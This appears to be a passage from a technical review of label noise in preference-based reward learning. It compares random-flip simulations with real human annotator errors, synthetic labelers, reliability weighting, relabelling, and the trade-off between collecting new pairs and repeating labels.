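Human errors are probably concentrated on hard pairs, whereas random flips affect obvious pairs just as often. Tests with random flips therefore make human errors look easier to find than they are, because wrong labels stand out on obvious pairs. These tests may also exaggerate the harm human errors do, since confusing two nearly equal answers should do little harm. This is less certain, because in the robot experiments by Li, Kethireddy and Das, errors on nearly equal clips did more harm than random flips in two of three tasks.

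Fatigue makes errors depend on when a person gave a label. Suppose the flip rate is 5% in the first half of a session and 35% in the second, for an average of 20%. A developer who knew both rates could weight the labels accordingly and get 25% more information from them than by weighting them equally. A random-flip test makes errors independent of time, so it understates how useful records of labeling time could be. It also understates how useful it could be to know who voted, since Arena has flagged thousands of votes as bot or adversarial activity.

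Tests with artificial flips leave out real disagreement altogether, because every label the researchers reverse counts as an error and a method gets credit for overriding it. If users split 60–40, a policy that always gives the majority's favourite can get a perfect score from a reward model that has learned the majority view, even though it pleases only 60% of users. These tests therefore favour methods that push the policy towards certainty.

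Finally, the stated flip rate usually understates the share of wrong labels, because the original labels already contain errors. If 15% are wrong to begin with, flipping 20% of all labels at random makes 29% wrong. This puts corrections such as rDPO at a disadvantage when researchers give them the injected rate as the true error rate.

### Human and synthetic labels for the same robots

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. Some policies learned from human labels. For these, 50 people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer, which could be a tie, became the label. Other policies learned from the labels of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The table gives each policy's return as a share of the return from a policy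 trained directly on the true reward, with human labels first.

| Stage of training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test after one round of labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

In the first row, people and the program judged identical clips, and the human labels produced better policies. The researchers think ties helped, since people often declared them and the program never did. Ties also explain part of the low agreement between the two sets of labels, which was 71% for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. A human tie could never match the program's choice, so the 42% of running labels that disagreed were not all reversals.

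The human-trained policies fell behind after the last round of labels, at step 190,000. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people guide a policy less well once its behaviour is close to the target. Yet the annotators agreed with each other more by then, with Fleiss' κ rising from about 0.1 to 0.45. The gap could also have widened because the policies spent the last 310,000 steps training on a reward model that received no new labels, which left them plenty of time to exploit its errors. The scoring could have added to the gap too, because it used the same formula that produced the synthetic labels. People may have wanted something slightly different, since the policy they trained to walk ran instead.

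The synthetic labeller in that study made no mistakes, so the study doesn't show whether adding flips would have reproduced the human results. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) comes closer to testing this. Human labels again did worse than synthetic ones, and the measured human error rate was 5% to 10%. Adding random errors to the synthetic labels at that rate had little effect in most games, although it did real harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Random errors therefore explained only part of the gap between human and synthetic labels.

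*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports a much larger mismatch, with human labels contradicting the true reward in 60% of comparisons on one dataset of a robot hand handling a pen and 55% on another. The researchers injected flips into four quadruped tasks, found that every preference-based method got worse as the flip rate neared 50%, and concluded that poor labels were the main limit on the pen tasks too. But inattention alone can't explain error rates above 50%, because even random clicking gives 50%. People may have been judging something that the reward formula doesn't measure, and a random-flip experiment on different tasks can't test that.

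### Simulated annotators for language models

The most encouraging evidence comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), in which Dubois, Li and colleagues ran the whole process twice. In one run, simulated annotators labelled the training pairs and judged the trained models. In the other, people did both, starting with 10,000 training pairs. The two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models the team trained itself.

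A single GPT-4 prompt matched human labels 65% of the time, close to the 66% agreement between two humans, but training on its labels could give qualitatively different results from training on human labels, especially on over-optimisation. Dubois and colleagues therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, then randomly flipped 25% of the training labels. The random flips were useful alongside the systematic differences between annotators.

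The ranking covered general training methods, such as PPO and choosing the best of many responses, none of them designed to handle noisy labels. Their performance also varied more than that of many noise-robust losses, which are only a few points apart. PPO, for example, raised the starting model's win rate against a fixed competitor from 44% to 55%. A simulator that ranks the general methods correctly might therefore still misrank the noise-robust losses.

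Using models instead of people to judge the final policy seems less risky when the improvement is large. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts and the original on 13.3%. The human majority preferred the trained policy on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%. People called more ties, but when they chose a side, they favoured the trained policy about as strongly as the models did. The test was small and the people weren't experts.

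### Reliability weights that made no difference

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tried giving more weight to reliable-looking comparisons in real preference data. Li tested more than ten signals from outside the choice itself, such as the annotator's English proficiency, and measured the change in log-loss, the average negative log of the probability given to each recorded choice.

Li used an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is small enough to ignore. An ordinary significance test can't show this, even when it finds no effect. Li set the limit at ±0.005, a change that would move a typical predicted probability from 60% to 60.3%.

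| Dataset | Comparisons | Best signal | Change in log-loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 3,300 | Agreement among judges, leaving one class out | +0.0002 (−0.0001 to +0.0004) |
| PRISM | 22,000 | English proficiency | +0.0001 (0.0000 to +0.0001) |
| Arena, original | 40,000 | Consistency of the pair | Weighting hurt |
| UltraFeedback | 75,000 | Cross-dimension signal | Weighting hurt |
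| Arena 140K | 98,000 | Language or fatigue | +0.0001 (0.0000 to +0.0001) |
| OASST1 | 31,000 | Number of reviews or language | 0.0000 (0.0000 to +0.0001) |

Li describes all six results as equivalent to zero, but the table includes an equivalence test for only four. For the original Arena data and UltraFeedback, the table reports that weighting hurt, but not by how much.

Given these results, we can't assume that plausible signs of reliability will help. The results are limited evidence about training a policy, because Li didn't train one. The test appears to fit one strength score to each chatbot, and Arena 140K has 53 chatbots. With 98,000 comparisons, random error in 53 scores adds only about 52/(2 × 98,000) = 0.0003 to the log-loss. Even perfect weights could gain no more than that by reducing random error, which is far inside the ±0.005 limit. A language model has more to gain from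 weighting because it has many more parameters and often a single label per pair. The OASST1 result is harder to dismiss. If its listed count of 1,782 also refers to fitted scores, random error would add about 0.03 to the log-loss, but weighting still didn't help.

Log-loss on these datasets also measures how well the model predicts recorded votes, including any biased ones. Weights that removed a bias shared by annotators could improve the policy even if they made log-loss worse.

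Li reports that reliability estimates for individual judges help, unlike signals about individual comparisons. That claim rests on benchmarks with known answers, where the results look too good. On JudgeBench, adjusting the majority vote's probabilities with a three-parameter curve raised its accuracy from 70% to 100%. No curve applied to the vote share could do that if A and B were correct equally often. But if the data coded the correct response as 1 in every pair, a curve could reach 100% by always predicting 1.

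### Selecting and relabelling real comparisons

A direct test would filter, relabel or reweight human comparisons, train a policy on them and have people judge its answers. The closest experiments each leave out one of these steps.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected sets of 2,000 pairs from OpenAI's summarisation data based on how much annotators agreed. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and compared its scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

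| Pairs selected | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Full range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on the full range had the best accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the policy trained with it had the best ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary. Training on the highest-agreement pairs didn't improve two of the three ROUGE scores. No person judged the policies' summaries. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a mix is best, but random selection, which was similar to the mix, did better on average against the experts' ratings. The case against the lowest-agreement pairs is much clearer.

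Metcalf and colleagues found the same pattern with the walker. Policies trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.55, 0.56 and 1.08 on the three tasks. Policies trained on random pairs scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01, and those trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement scored 0.44, 0.49 and 0.87. Unanimous pairs are often easy ones, so a dataset made only of them contains little information about finer differences. Pairs with the lowest agreement are often close to ties, and their labels are nearly random.

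Relabelling has better support, at least as a way to find wrong labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People then agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. This shows that models can find labels in existing data that people consider wrong, not just simulated errors, but it doesn't show how much a policy gains from the corrections. RGPO, the Dawid–Skene method described earlier, trained policies on reweighted human labels and usually improved them, though the scores came from automatic benchmarks.

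### New pairs or repeated labels?

A developer who expects noisy labels can spend a fixed budget on more pairs or on several labels per pair. Suppose 20% of labels flip at random, and annotators would all report the same preference on a pair if nobody made a mistake. A majority vote of three is wrong when two or three labels flip, which happens with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

The earlier factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² then gives the amount of data needed to match one clean label per pair.

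| Plan | Flip rate | Pairs needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 20% | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 1.59 | 4.78 |

Voting reduces the number of pairs needed by 43% but raises the number of labels by 72%, so the budget is better spent on new pairs. Recording whether each vote was 3–0 or 2–1 helps only a little, lowering the 4.78 to 4.54. Voting also needs more labels at every other flip rate below 50%, from three times as many when there are hardly any flips to a third more as the rate approaches 50%. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for crowd-labelled data when examples are cheap and the workers are good enough.

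The conclusion reverses when pairs are expensive. In this example, voting becomes cheaper once producing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, as it might if an expert has to write each prompt. It also reverses when the developer has no more pairs to label.

If a pair already has several labels, whether to combine them depends on the model. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) finds that training on every label works better when the model fits the data well, while training on majority votes is more robust but slower to learn. In *Quantity vs Quality* (2022), training on majority votes beat training on all the raw labels in every setting, because a network trained on the raw labels had to learn to ignore the wrong ones. Neither approach fixes an error that most annotators make.

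Even a developer who mostly buys new pairs needs some repeats, since single labels can't easily separate flips from close calls. In the example above, a second label on 300 pairs would estimate the flip rate to within about 4 percentage points. With real annotators, that estimate would also include close calls and differences in taste, so the developer would need further votes or retests to separate them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used 75 of its 1,047 judgements for such retests. Because of how often people changed their minds about slight preferences, it evaluated its reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference.
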